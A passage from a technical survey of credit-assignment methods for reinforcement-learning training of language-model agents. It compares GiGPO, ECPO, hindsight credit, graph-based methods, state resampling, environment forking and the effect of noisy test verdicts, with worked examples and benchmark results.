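The comparison also measures training in updates, which excludes the compute used by the critic. The step-level method estimated the value of every visited state by running eight more rollouts from it. At the lowest density, its 16 rollouts visited over 3,000 states, so each update needed about 26,000 extra partial rollouts. Trajectory-level credit used only the original 16. A learned critic would need far less compute but would be less accurate. The experiment shows that better credit reduces the number of updates, but not whether it reduces total compute.

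### Density or length?

A common explanation for noisy credit is that agent tasks are long. Zhang writes that the problem gets worse as trajectories grow more complex, and mentions a software-repair setup in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. Pernot and Retault argue that length matters only insofar as it adds routine turns. On their account, trajectory-level credit should remain competitive in long tasks where most turns matter.

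Diluted Doors can't separate the effect of density from the effect of length. The number of decisions is always four, so lowering the density also increases the length, and a curve proportional to the square root of the number of turns would fit equally well.

A calculation for this environment suggests that length matters more than Pernot and Retault say. If the policy picks every option equally often and the gradients of different turns are uncorrelated, a perfect critic's advantage over trajectory-level credit is $\sqrt{1.5\,T - 0.5}$, where $T$ is the number of turns. This gives 2.35 for 4 turns and 17.5 for 204, close to the measured 2.30 and 17.41. The number of real decisions does not appear in the formula, so a task with 204 real decisions would show the same gap as one with 4 decisions and 200 routine turns. When there are more real decisions, each has a smaller effect on the reward,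 and a perfect critic gives it a correspondingly smaller, less noisy advantage value. Trajectory-level credit attaches the noise of the whole return to every turn in both cases.

The factor of $1/\rho$ is therefore valid for adding routine turns to a fixed set of decisions, but not for comparing two tasks of equal length and different density. Length alone doesn't give a universal multiplier either. A 100-turn task with an even choice at every turn has about 11 times the variance of one where 95 of the choices are 99% predictable. To predict the noise for a real agent, we would need to know how unpredictable its policy is at each turn and how many turns affect the return. Pernot and Retault ran no experiments on language-model agents, and they note that nobody has measured decision density in such systems. They suggest estimating it by trying alternative actions and checking whether the returns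 change.

### Baselines that subtract luck

Besides routine turns, luck also adds noise to the return, for instance when a server happens to be down. An ordinary baseline is the return we expected before the action, so it can't account for luck that came later. A *hindsight baseline* also uses information from after the action to estimate what return was likely given how lucky the rollout was. In the earlier football example, where Alice wins because of a strong teammate, it would take the teammate's skill into account, so Alice's mistakes would get little credit for the win.

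*Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* adds hindsight information to the baseline and requires that information to be independent of the credited action, given the state. Under this condition, the average update remains correct, and the variance of the advantage is never higher than with an ordinary baseline. If the information reveals the action, the baseline can subtract the action's own effect along with the luck.

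The earlier example of fetching a data file, where downloading succeeds 40% of the time and rebuilding 60%, shows the difference. Suppose the baseline uses a monitor that records whether the server is up, even when the agent doesn't contact it. The expected return, averaged over the agent's two options, is then 0.7 when the server is up and 0.3 when it is down. If the baseline instead uses the agent's own download log, which shows a completed download, a failed one or none, it also reveals which option the agent chose.

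| Baseline | Average advantage of downloading | Average advantage of rebuilding | Variance of the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return at the start | −0.1 | +0.1 | 0.25 |
| Expected return given the server monitor | −0.1 | +0.1 | 0.21 |
| Expected return given the download log | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |

The monitor lowers the variance by 16% without changing the average advantages. The download log gives the lowest variance, but the agent learns nothing from it about which option is better. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment* compares this failure to learned helplessness, because the agent attributes the whole outcome to chance.

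For most tasks, nobody knows in advance which information is safe to use. The method therefore trains one network to summarise the whole rollout in a way that predicts the return, and another to predict the action from that summary. It penalises the first network whenever the second predicts the action better than it could from the state alone. How independent the summary is of the action depends on how well this training works. In a simple choice task with artificial noise in the reward, the performance of ordinary training fell sharply as the noise increased, while the hindsight method was hardly affected. But with very little noise, the hindsight method's performance dropped, because its summary still contained traces of the action and it attributed part of the action's effect to chance. Weakening the penalty made this problem much worse.

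The gain can be large when luck dominates the return. In a second test, the agent had to pick up a key early to earn a reward of 1 at a door much later. In between, it collected ten apples, each worth 1 in some episodes and 10 in others. The apples' total value varied by far more than the door's reward, and a standard method with an ordinary critic needed around three billion steps to open the door 80% of the time. The hindsight method solved the task quickly and consistently. When every apple was worth 1, both methods solved it.

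### Replaying a rollout with the same luck

Another way to remove luck is to rerun a rollout with a different action but the same random events. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* replaces some of a finished rollout's actions with fresh samples from the policy and simulates what would have happened. Wherever the replay is in the same state and takes the same action as the original, it reuses the original random event, and elsewhere it draws a new one. An action's credit is its average effect on the return over many combinations of replaced actions. (The averaging rule, the Shapley value, comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among its members.)

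The main test is Skill vs. Luck, the 100-step environment described earlier. The first action leads either to a skill branch, where the last action decides the outcome, or to a luck branch, where a coin flip decides it. Trajectory-level credit assignment gives all 100 actions equal credit after a lucky coin flip, although 99 of them had no effect. Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment gives the last action no credit on the luck branch, and it gives the first action more credit on the skill branch than on the luck branch.

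Several other methods did as well as Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment or better when no noise was added. When every reward included random noise with a standard deviation of 3, it did better than all the others, while PPO and a basic policy-gradient method failed. An agent that has learned the right last action earns only 0.5 more on the skill branch than on the luck branch. By the sample-size formula, detecting this difference would take about 570 episodes of each branch, even if the noise entered each return only once. The training budget was 3,000 episodes. When two versions of a rollout share the same noise, the noise cancels out of the difference between their returns.

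To estimate what would have happened after a different action, the method needs a simulator that can continue from any state that action leads to. A single replay per rollout doubles the number of simulated steps. In Skill vs. Luck, this was worthwhile because training took at most a quarter as many episodes. In another test, the agent had to take up to 25 correct actions in a row to earn the full reward. Random replacements usually broke the sequence, so most replays earned no reward and the credit estimates became noisy as the required sequence grew longer. With 16 replays per rollout, the method still needed fewer episodes than the methods it was compared with, but not fewer simulated steps. All of these environments are tiny compared with a software repository, where replaying even one action means restoring files, processes and network responses.

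### Hindsight credit for language-model agents

Two recent methods adapt hindsight to language-model agents without training a separate critic. Both start from the same ratio. Let $h(a\mid s)$ be the probability that the policy took action $a$ in state $s$, given that the rollout later succeeded. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{h(a\mid s)}{\pi(a\mid s)} = \frac{P(\text{success}\mid s,a)}{P(\text{success}\mid s)}.$$

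If the policy takes an action 10% of the time but 30% of successful rollouts contain it, the action triples the chance of success. The ratio of these two frequencies is 1 for an action that doesn't affect success. Estimating the ratio by counting would require many successful rollouts from the same state, so the two methods estimate it in other ways.

After a successful rollout, HCAPO, the method of Tan and colleagues, puts the final outcome into the prompt of the agent's own language model and computes the probability the model assigns to each action it took. With a 7-billion-parameter model, HCAPO raised the success rate from GRPO's 77.6% to 91.4% on ALFWorld, and from 66.1% to 73.8% on WebShop, a simulated online shop. The extra scoring took about 8% of the training time. WebShop rollouts averaged about 5.8 steps, compared with 7.8 under GRPO, which suggests that the agent dropped some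 unnecessary steps. These tasks are short, though, so the results don't show how well the method works over a hundred routine turns.

HCAPO divides each action's hindsight score by the average score of all the actions in the rollout, instead of by that action's original probability, as the true ratio requires. This can reverse the ranking of actions. Suppose the average score is 0.6. A routine action that the model finds 97% probable beforehand and 98% probable in hindsight has a true ratio of about 1, but its estimated ratio is 1.6. A decisive action that rises from 10% to 30% has a true ratio of 3, but its estimated ratio is 0.5. HCAPO also sets negative hindsight terms to zero in successful rollouts, so a useless step may get no extra credit but keeps its full trajectory-level credit.

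Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the scores depend on the model's reasoning ability, which is a problem for small models. They also acknowledge that prompts containing the outcome differ from those the policy normally receives. A model that has wrongly learned that clearing a cache fixes bugs would presumably rate that step as very plausible in hindsight.

Sometimes transcripts can't show which action is better. Zhang gives a formal example, which we can picture as an agent choosing between two download servers. A hidden setting makes the agent use server A on half the days and server B on the others, and every download succeeds. It may be that A always works and B works only on the days the agent uses it, or the reverse. Choosing A rather than B raises the success rate by 50 points in the first case and lowers it by 50 in the second. The transcripts are identical in both cases, so more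 rollouts of the same kind wouldn't help tell them apart. Zhang shows that the cases can be distinguished by restoring the hidden state and trying both actions.

*GraphHCA* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) estimates the success probabilities from the rollouts. If each action always leads to the same next state, the ratio equals the chance of success from the next state divided by the chance from the current one. GraphHCA merges identical states across a group's rollouts into a graph and works backwards from the successes and failures to estimate each state's chance of success. It then compares the actions taken from the same state and adds the result to the trajectory-level advantage. On ALFWorld, its success rate was up to 24.6 points higher than GRPO's and up to 4.7 points higher than the best competing step-level method's.

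The estimate fails if the environment is random. In the data-file example, a download made while the server happens to be up raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.8, a ratio of 1.6. Rebuilding is the better choice but raises it only to 0.6, a ratio of 1.2. Merging also assumes that the chance of success depends only on the environment's current state. Two agents looking at the same files can have different odds if only one has already read the error log.

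With small groups, GraphHCA may also have to estimate a state's chance of success from a single rollout. If only one of eight rollouts deletes the cache and only that one succeeds, the estimate for the resulting state is high, and the deletion gets the same step-level advantage of +2.65 that GRPO gives a lone success. If no other rollout visited the state where the agent made its choice, GraphHCA has nothing to compare the action with and gives it no step-level credit.

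## Comparing actions taken from the same state

GraphHCA is one of several methods that compare actions taken from the same state. Group-in-Group Policy Optimization (GiGPO) is a simpler one, and most of the methods below are meant to improve on it. GiGPO finds *anchor states*, which are states that several rollouts in the same group reach, and compares what happened after each action the agent took there.

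### How GiGPO finds anchors and assigns credit

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough*, describe the procedure. After sampling a group, the trainer gathers all visits to each state. In their own implementation, two visits count as the same state only if the environment reports the same identifier or, where there is none, if the observation text matches exactly after minor clean-up. For visit $t$ of rollout $i$ to state $s$, the trainer adds up the later rewards, discounted by 5% per step, to get a future return $G_{i,t}$. It then compares this with the mean $\mu_s$ and standard deviation $\sigma_s$ of the future returns over all visits to $s$, and adds the result to the trajectory-level advantage $A_i$:

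$$\hat A_{i,t} = A_i + \omega\,\frac{G_{i,t}-\mu_s}{\sigma_s}.$$

The weight $\omega$ was 1 in the experiments below. Because of the discount, a success 10 steps later counts for 0.60 and one 30 steps later for 0.21, so GiGPO can favour faster routes even where every rollout succeeds. The calculations below omit the discount. The trajectory-level term stays in the sum, so it still adds noise at routine turns.

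Comparing actions taken from the same state divides an already small group of rollouts. All eight rollouts share the starting state but then separate. If the policy chose evenly between two actions at every turn and each sequence of actions led to a different state, each state would get four visits after one turn, two after two turns and one after three. The visits at each state are then split among the actions taken there. Correctly ranking two actions with success rates of 90% and 50% nine times in ten takes about four rollouts of each, so only the starting state would have enough in this example.

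Environments differ in how often states recur. In a household simulation or a web shop, different routes lead back to the same room or page. In a software repository, almost any edit creates a new state, so exact matches are presumably rare after the first few edits.

### One success against six out of seven

Li and colleagues argue that these small comparisons make GiGPO unstable. In their example from ALFWorld, eight rollouts pass through one state. Seven take action A, and six of those succeed. The eighth takes action B and also succeeds.

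Seven of the eight visits end in success, so each success gets +0.38 and the failure gets −2.65. B's only visit succeeds, so its credit is +0.38, while A's seven visits average −0.05. The update therefore favours B, although the data provide almost no evidence about which action is better. If both were equally good, the single failure would still have fallen on one of A's visits seven times in eight.

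Li and colleagues call a state a *divergent anchor* if the group took at least one action there more than once, while other actions may have been tried only once. The share of such states rose from 9% to 28% during training. We would expect this increase as the policy settles on a preferred action in each state and tries the others only occasionally. Li and colleagues attribute the reward swings they saw late in GiGPO training to these states.

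The problem that Li and colleagues call "divergent anchor bias" is noise rather than bias. Suppose action A has a true success rate of six in seven and action B has a true success rate of one in two. B's average credit is +0.32 when its single trial succeeds and −1.90 when it fails. Its overall average is −0.79, which is correctly negative, since B is the worse action. The expected excess credit that Li and colleagues derive for B counts only the groups in which B succeeds. In this example, B comes out ahead of A by luck in about a third of groups, and later updates can correct that, as in the averaging argument.

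GRPO would also favour B. Because all eight rollouts pass through the state, their trajectory-level advantages equal their step-level advantages, so GiGPO's extra term just doubles them. As with GRPO, an unlucky failure by B among successes would distort the credit more than its lucky success does, because B would then get −2.65.

### Shrinkage and the variance gate

Li and colleagues' remedy, Evidence-Calibrated Policy Optimization (ECPO), changes the step-level term in two ways. It first groups visits by action, so that differently worded versions of one command count together, and moves each action's average return towards the average for the state. If action $u$ has $n_u$ visits with average return $\bar G_u$, the adjusted estimate is

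$$\tilde\mu_u = \frac{n_u\bar G_u+\kappa\mu_s}{n_u+\kappa}.$$

This is *shrinkage*. It acts as if each action had $\kappa$ extra visits with the state's average result, so it moves an action with one visit a long way and an action with fifty hardly at all. With the setting used in the experiments, $\kappa=2$, the example gives

$$\tilde\mu_A=\frac{6+2(0.875)}{9}\approx 0.861,\qquad \tilde\mu_B=\frac{1+2(0.875)}{3}\approx 0.917.$$

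The gap between the actions falls from 0.143 to 0.056, but B is still ahead. No value of $\kappa$ would reverse the order, because shrinkage towards a common average never moves an estimate past that average.

ECPO then divides each action's distance from the state average by the standard deviation of the shrunken estimates, which is only 0.031 here. This undoes nearly all of the shrinkage. B gets a credit of +1.34, compared with +1.40 without shrinkage and +0.38 under GiGPO. Li and colleagues prove that shrinkage cuts the excess credit of a lone success to a third, but their proof assumes the divisor stays the same.

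The *variance gate* then multiplies the step-level credit by a weight between 0 and 1. It splits the variance of the returns at a state into a part between actions, $B_s$, and a part within actions, $W_s$:

$$\rho_s=\tanh\!\left(\frac{n_s}{2}\right)\frac{B_s}{B_s+W_s}.$$

Here $n_s$ is the number of visits to the state. In the example, $B_s\approx 0.0022$ and $W_s\approx 0.107$, because nearly all the variation comes from A succeeding only sometimes. The weight is about 0.02, which reduces B's step-level credit to +0.03, so the gate accounts for almost all of the reduction.

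However, an appendix adds two rules that change this result. ECPO gives step-level credit only at states at least seven steps into the task. Among those states, it raises any weight below 0.5 to 0.5 if the state has at least two visits, two different actions and some variation in returns. Li and colleagues call this minimum optional but list 0.5 among their settings for both main benchmarks. Under these rules, the weight in the example changes from 0.02 to zero early in the task and to 0.5 later, where B gets +0.67, more than it got under GiGPO.

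The table shows B's step-level credit for several records at a state deep enough to qualify.

| A's record | B's record | GiGPO | ECPO without the minimum weight | ECPO with the minimum weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 7 | 1 of 1 | +0.38 | +0.03 | +0.67 |
| 0 of 7 | 1 of 1 | +2.65 | +1.34 | +1.34 |
| 7 of 7 | 0 of 1 | −2.65 | −1.34 | −1.34 |
| 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 | +1.00 | +0.76 | +0.76 |

ECPO halves the largest credits, those for a single result that contradicts a uniform record. But the gate can't detect weak evidence when no action has both a success and a failure, because the within-action variance is zero and the formula attributes all the variation to the choice of action. In the last row, the weight is 0.76 even though the comparison has about the least evidence possible: two rollouts that took different actions, one of which succeeded.

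### What ECPO gained

The results are better than you would expect from this example. Li and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 with groups of eight and report success rates averaged over three training runs.

| Benchmark and model size | GRPO | GiGPO | ECPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 1.5 billion | 72.8% | 87.5% | 92.7% |
| WebShop, 1.5 billion | 52.6% | 64.6% | 71.9% |
| ALFWorld, 7 billion | 77.6% | 90.8% | 91.9% |
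| WebShop, 7 billion | 66.1% | 72.4% | 74.7% |

With the smaller model, ECPO beats GiGPO by 5.2 points on ALFWorld. The standard deviation between runs is under one point, so the improvement is probably real. However, success on tasks that involve two objects fell from 91.7% to 81.7%. With the larger model, the gains of 1.1 and 2.3 points are no bigger than the variation between runs. ECPO also gained about one point on question answering with a search engine, where an agent has at most four turns.

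In runs with the smaller model on ALFWorld, shrinkage alone reached 89.8%, the gate alone 89.6%, and the two together 92.7%. Nobody tested the seven-step rule or the minimum weight separately, so we don't know how much each contributed. Li and colleagues also report that shrinkage lowered the standard deviation of the step-level advantages by 28–40%, which they take as evidence that it restrains lucky actions. But in the example with A and B, the standard deviation falls by 41% even though B's credit more than triples before the gate is applied. The standard deviation falls because all seven visits to A, including the one that failed, get the same credit.

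Another experiment varied the group size, again with the smaller model on ALFWorld.

| Rollouts per group | GiGPO | ECPO |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 71.9% | 76.6% |
| 8 | 87.5% | 92.7% |
| 10 | 90.6% | 94.5% |

The other settings stayed the same, so larger groups used proportionally more rollouts. ECPO with eight rollouts beat GiGPO with ten, which suggests that using the evidence better helped more than adding two rollouts per group. With four rollouts, it helped only about as much as adding one, interpolating between GiGPO's results for four and eight. Doubling the group from four to eight added about 16 points with either method, three times the gain from switching from GiGPO to ECPO at any group size.

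### Pooling outcomes across rollouts

GiGPO scores each visit to a state by the outcome of that rollout. If several rollouts later reach the same state, their outcomes can be pooled, so that an action tried only once is credited using the outcomes of every rollout that reached that state. *Group-Graph Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* does this by setting a state's value to the average discounted outcome of all visits to it and basing part of an action's credit on the change in value from one state to the next.

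The method also scales these changes by their standard deviation over the whole graph of states, rather than over the actions at one state. This avoids a problem in ECPO. If B leads to a state that no other rollout visited, it raises the estimated value from 0.875 to 1, but this gain of 0.125 stays small compared with the gain of 0.6 from a step that raises the value from 0.2 to 0.8. The method still doesn't discount a value estimated from a single visit, and it keeps a second term that compares actions locally.

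GraphGPO (Cheng, He and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution*) replaces the average outcome with the distance to success. Like GraphHCA, it merges identical states into a graph, but it then finds the shortest known path from each state to success, counting each action as one step in the simplest case. An action gets more credit the closer it brings the agent to success, whatever happened later in that rollout. A state with no known path is treated as one step farther away than the most distant state that has one.

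The graph can give credit to good steps in failed rollouts. In early training on ALFWorld with groups of eight, Cheng and colleagues classed 22.0% of the steps in failed rollouts as progress and 65.3% of the steps in successful rollouts as no progress. Trajectory-level credit gives both kinds of step the wrong sign. The graph can also expose a detour. If one rollout deletes the cache before making the fix and another reaches the same later state without deleting anything, the deletion lies on a longer path and gets less credit.

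But a shortest path shows only that success is possible. If the shortest successful paths from two states are equally long, the states have the same distance, even if all seven rollouts from one succeed and only one of seven from the other does. Cheng and colleagues prove that their method ranks actions correctly by distance in a deterministic environment, which is different from ranking them by how often the policy succeeds afterwards. The average used by *Group-Graph Policy Optimization* is noisier but more relevant for separating reliable strategies from lucky ones.

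All of these methods depend on rollouts reaching the same state by chance. When they don't, GiGPO and ECPO fall back on trajectory-level credit, and GraphGPO keeps a trajectory-level term for the same reason.

### Restarting from a chosen state

A trainer can also create a shared state by returning to a state from an earlier rollout and starting a new group of eight rollouts there, even if the policy would rarely reach that state on its own. *Variance-Optimal State Resampling for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) works out which states give the most information for a fixed number of rollouts.

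Let $d(s)$ be how often the policy visits state $s$ and $\sigma(s)$ the standard deviation of the return from there. The trainer starts rollouts from states with frequencies $\mu(s)$ and multiplies each contribution by $d(s)/\mu(s)$, which keeps the average update unchanged. If gradients are about equally large in all states, the part of the variance that depends on $\mu$ is

$$\sum_s \frac{d(s)^2\,\sigma(s)^2}{\mu(s)},$$

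and the choice that minimises it is $\mu(s)\propto d(s)\,\sigma(s)$. Survey statisticians know this rule as Neyman allocation, in which a pollster interviews more people in groups that are large or divided.

Suppose 90% of visits are to states from which the policy succeeds 1% of the time, and 10% are to states from which it succeeds half the time. The rule gives the second kind 36% of the samples instead of 10%, which lowers the variance by 43%. As the policy improves, states near the goal stop producing a mix of successes and failures, and the best restart points move back towards the beginning.

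The correction factor $d(s)/\mu(s)$ is then proportional to $1/\sigma(s)$, the same form as GRPO's division by the standard deviation. That division distorts task weights under ordinary sampling, but it would be the right correction if the trainer sampled states by this rule.

The practical method, VSR, only approximates the rule. It stores states from recent successful rollouts and estimates the chance of success from each one without running anything extra. For a state a fraction $\alpha$ of the way through a successful rollout, on a task where a share $p_0$ of the fresh rollouts succeeded, the estimate is $\hat p=(1-\alpha)p_0+\alpha$. VSR restarts from that state with probability proportional to $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)}$. This probability is highest 43% of the way through the rollout if one in eight fresh rollouts succeeded, and at the start if at least half did.

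Restarts made up 30% of each batch in the agent experiments. The number of rollouts didn't change, and restarted rollouts are shorter because the agent doesn't regenerate the earlier steps. For the same number of updates, training a 1.5-billion-parameter model took 39 million generated tokens with VSR and 81 million without. Even if the restarted rollouts had used no tokens, the total would have fallen by only about 30%, so the other rollouts must have become shorter too. For a 3-billion-parameter model, VSR reduced generated tokens by only 5%.

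Wang and colleagues added VSR to GiGPO and tested it on Sokoban and on BabyAI, in which an agent follows instructions in a grid of rooms.

| Benchmark and model size | GiGPO | GiGPO with VSR |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, 1.5 billion | 12.7% | 18.8% |
| BabyAI, 1.5 billion | 30.4% | 47.6% |
| Sokoban, 3 billion | 21.5% | 25.9% |
| BabyAI, 3 billion | 42.9% | 49.1% |

Most of these figures come from one training run and 128 test maps per environment. With so few maps, chance alone could explain the Sokoban gains. The 17-point gain on BabyAI is too large for that, but part of it could still come from luck in the training run.

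Most of the gain seems to come from restarting from stored states, not from choosing those with the highest estimated variance. When the trainer picked stored states at random, the smaller model still reached 46.1% on BabyAI. Three further runs of each version averaged 48.2% when choosing by estimated variance and 44.0% when choosing at random, but results varied enough between runs that this difference may be due to chance. Keeping the stored states fresh mattered more, as the result was 36.7% when the trainer filled the store early and never updated it.

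A restart tests only what the agent does from that point on. If the trainer restarts after the cache deletion, all eight rollouts share the deletion, so comparing them can't show whether it helped. VSR excludes the earlier steps from the loss, so it doesn't reinforce the deletion again. It also needs a success before it can store any states. For hard mathematics problems, Wang and colleagues had to begin with partial solutions from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. They describe VSR as biased because it stores only successful rollouts and doesn't estimate the exact correction factor. It trains the agent partly from states that the agent may rarely reach from the beginning.

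### Forking a coding environment

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, apply branching to software repair, where states rarely recur but software can often save and restore them. After a rollout, their trainer selects up to four decisions, restores the repository to its state at each one, makes the agent take a different action, and lets it continue to the end. If the original rollout has return $R(\tau)$ and the branch has return $R(\tilde\tau_t)$, the original action at that step gets the advantage

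$$\hat A_t=R(\tau)-R(\tilde\tau_t).$$

The advantage at the branching step is +1 if only the original rollout succeeded, −1 if only the branch did, and 0 if both succeeded or both failed. All other steps keep the trajectory-level advantage, which is not divided by the standard deviation.

The method picks branch points by scoring each step on how uncertain the policy was about its action, measured by the entropy of its token probabilities. It excludes steps with entropy below 0.4, because the policy would almost always have taken the same action there. It raises the score by up to 60% for actions that are likely to change something. File edits get the largest bonus, followed by shell commands and then tests, while file reads get none.

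A fork removes luck from before the branch point but not luck from after it. The rollout that deleted a cache and then fixed the bug was the only success among eight. Suppose the deletion had no effect and the agent had not yet found the bug, leaving it a one-in-eight chance of success whatever it did next. The branch would then fail seven times in eight, and the deletion would get an average advantage of +0.875, exactly what the trajectory-level method would give it. If the agent had already worked out the right edit and had a 90% chance of success, the branch would usually succeed too, and the deletion would get only +0.1 on average. To remove the later luck, the trainer would also have to rerun the rest of the rollout several times after the original action.

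This matches the condition that Li, Wang and colleagues derive for a fork to reduce the variance of the advantage. The outcomes of the original and the branch must be sufficiently correlated, which happens when the situation at the branch point already predicts much of the result. The covariance they measured between original and branch outcomes from similar starting points rose from 0.044 to 0.128 during training, but they note that this increase alone doesn't prove that the variance fell.

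They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 3,472 tasks, with 24,000 ordinary rollouts in groups of eight. There were fewer groups (3,000) than tasks, so the policy had almost no chance to retry a strategy on the same task in a later update. On SWE-bench Verified, the average success rate over three training runs was 36.4% with ordinary GRPO and 41.7% with forks. On two other sets of software issues, forks raised the success rate by 4.8 and 4.7 points.

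Forking increased training time from 188 to 321 GPU-hours. The branches took 133 GPU-hours, only about four fifths as much as the original rollouts, which means many rollouts must have had fewer than four forks or forked late. Li, Wang and colleagues also gave ordinary GRPO the same training time as the forking run, on the same hardware. It completed 37,824 rollouts instead of 24,000 but improved only from 36.4% to 36.7%. At that stage of training, comparing actions within rollouts was a much better use of compute than generating more rollouts.

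After training, the agent also became somewhat more consistent. With eight attempts per issue, it solved 57.7% of issues at least once, up from 53.8%, and 23.9% every time, up from 18.7%. On issues it solved at least once, its average success rate rose from about 67% to 71%.

Forks could also help by finding more successes to learn from. To test this, Li, Wang and colleagues compared two uses of the same forks, giving each method 48 GPU-hours per training run. GRPO without forks had a success rate of 33.3%. Replacing a failed rollout with a successful branch before applying ordinary GRPO raised the rate to 34.4%, while using the forks to assign credit raised it to 36.2%. Results varied by less than a percentage point between training runs, so assigning credit seems to help beyond supplying more successes.

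One fork per rollout gave a gain of 2.2 points, four gave 5.3, and sixteen gave 5.6. Each fork adds one continuation, which is far too few to tell whether a particular action was good, so the benefit must come from averaging over many forks on different tasks. In 12% of the forks, the alternative was an invalid command, which can make the original action look better than it was. Filtering out these forks raised the success rate only from 36.2% to 36.4% in a single-run comparison.

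Forking's advantage depends on restoring states accurately and with little overhead. In a test with one training run per setting and the smaller budget, Li, Wang and colleagues multiplied the overhead of saving, restoring and replaying. At twice the normal overhead, forking still led by 34.8% to 33.4%, but at four times it fell slightly behind, at 33.2%. An agent that sends emails or changes records on a live website may not be able to return to an earlier state at all. Even a repository can behave differently after restoration if its tests depend on timing or the network, so the training set included only tasks that had passed a repeatability check.

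## Flaky tests and unpredictable environments

All of these methods take the final score as correct. In practice, a test can fail on a correct patch because a timer runs out, or pass on a wrong one because the bug appears only when the tests run in a certain order. A download can also fail halfway through an otherwise good rollout. If such errors strike each rollout separately, more rollouts average them out, and we can calculate how many more. (Errors that hit all the rollouts of a task together don't average out in this way.)

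### How random errors raise the number of rollouts

Let $a$ be the false-positive rate, the probability that a failed rollout gets a passing score, and $b$ the false-negative rate, the probability that a successful one gets a failing score. A strategy with a true success probability of $p$ then appears to succeed with probability

$$p(1-b)+(1-p)a = a+(1-a-b)\,p.$$

The observed gap between two strategies is therefore $(1-a-b)(p_1-p_2)$. The number of rollouts needed scales with the inverse square of the gap, so it grows by a factor of roughly $1/(1-a-b)^2$, or about 1.6 when both error rates are 10%.

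When the true success probabilities are 0.9 and 0.5, the observed probabilities are 0.82 and 0.5, and the test from the earlier sample-size table needs about 31 rollouts per strategy instead of 17. The number of rollouts grows by more than a factor of 1.6 because the better strategy's results also become more variable. The table below gives the rollouts per strategy for this pair and two others.

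| True success probabilities | No errors | 10% false negatives | 10% false positives | 10% of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 17 | 25 | 20 | 31 |
| 0.6 and 0.5 | 385 | 481 | 464 | 606 |
| 0.02 and 0.01 | 2,316 | 2,578 | 19,496 | 24,391 |

When successes are rare, false positives do far more damage than false negatives. In the last row, a 10% false-positive rate makes the strategies appear to succeed 11.8% and 10.9% of the time, and most of those passes are errors. If a policy solves a task 1% of the time, even a 1% false-positive rate makes half of its passes wrong. If the policy never solves the task, the same rate puts at least one false success into 8% of groups of eight. In nearly all of those groups, the misgraded rollout is the only success, so training strongly reinforces it.

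### When noisy scores still push in the right direction

In the formula for the expected update, the errors replace $p_1-p_2$ with $(1-a-b)(p_1-p_2)$. On average, then, the update still favours the better strategy as long as $a+b$ is below 1. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this implies for a whole training run. They sort a model's answers to a problem into recurring types, each either correct or incorrect. If $x$ is the total probability of the incorrect types, then in the simplest case, with one type of each kind, GRPO changes it at a rate proportional to

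$$-\frac{1-a-b}{\sigma}\,x^2(1-x)^2,$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the observed returns. Everything except $1-a-b$ is positive, so its sign decides the direction. If $a+b<1$, wrong answers die out. At exactly 1, the scores carry no information and the policy only drifts at random. Above 1, the grader passes wrong answers more often than correct ones, and training makes the model worse. Rad and colleagues conclude that below the threshold, noise changes the rate of learning but not its fate.

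The slowdown depends on how often the policy solves the task. With both error rates at 10%, the average update shrinks by a fifth on a task the policy solves half the time. It shrinks by half on a task the policy solves 5% of the time, because the errors also inflate $\sigma$ on that task.

This analysis follows the average update, as if groups were very large and steps very small. Real updates fluctuate around the average, so the policy can settle on the worse strategy. In the earlier random-walk model, with success probabilities of 0.55 and 0.5 and the middle step size, error rates of 10% raise this risk from 14% to 19%. They also raise the number of rollouts needed to learn the better strategy from about 2,200 to 2,700. Smaller steps can bring the risk back to 14%, but learning then takes about 3,400 rollouts. Rad and colleagues estimate that training needs about twice as many steps when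 $1-a-b$ falls to 0.5. Their estimate is right for the average speed at a fixed step size, but keeping the risk constant takes about four times as many rollouts.

They also assume there is no KL penalty. With one, their equations show that training stops where the push from the rewards balances the pull towards the original model. Noise that weakens the push therefore leaves the final policy closer to the original.

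The assumption most likely to fail is that every strategy has the same error rates. Suppose one strategy writes correct patches 60% of the time and another 50%, but a fifth of the first strategy's correct patches are too slow for the test suite's time limit. The observed success rates are then 48% and 50%. Training favours the worse strategy even though $a+b$ is far below 1 for both, and more rollouts make this mistake more likely.

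In *SWE-Master*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained coding agents on real software issues. Early in training, about 20% of rollouts earned nothing because they ran out of turns, tokens or time before the agent submitted a patch. About 24.3% of these, or roughly 5% of all rollouts, had already fixed the issue. The agents in these rollouts had kept writing and rerunning tests, so the scoring penalised checking as well as indecision. Song and colleagues changed the rules so that when the budget runs out, the software submits whatever patch exists, and a correct one earns half the normal reward.

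### Testing the threshold

To test their prediction, Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 10,239 Python problems, in groups of eight, and randomly flipped the test verdicts at chosen rates. They trained five models at each setting, with two passes over the problems. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8% of 594 held-out problems on the first attempt.

| False positives | False negatives | $1-a-b$ | Solved after training |
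|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The direction of learning changes where the theory predicts. All runs stopped after 1,410 steps, when the noisy ones still had lower accuracy, so we don't know whether noisy and clean training would end at the same accuracy.

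The two settings at 0.3 show that the kind of error matters, since the one with false negatives gave the better result. Rad and colleagues say that this supports their convergence rates, but those rates predict faster progress late in training when there are no false negatives. The early phase of training explains the result better. On a task that the model solves 12.8% of the time, a 70% false-positive rate means that only 17% of the rewarded programs are correct. With false negatives alone, every rewarded program is correct. Rewards are rare, but the average update for a group of eight is still about 25% larger than with false positives.

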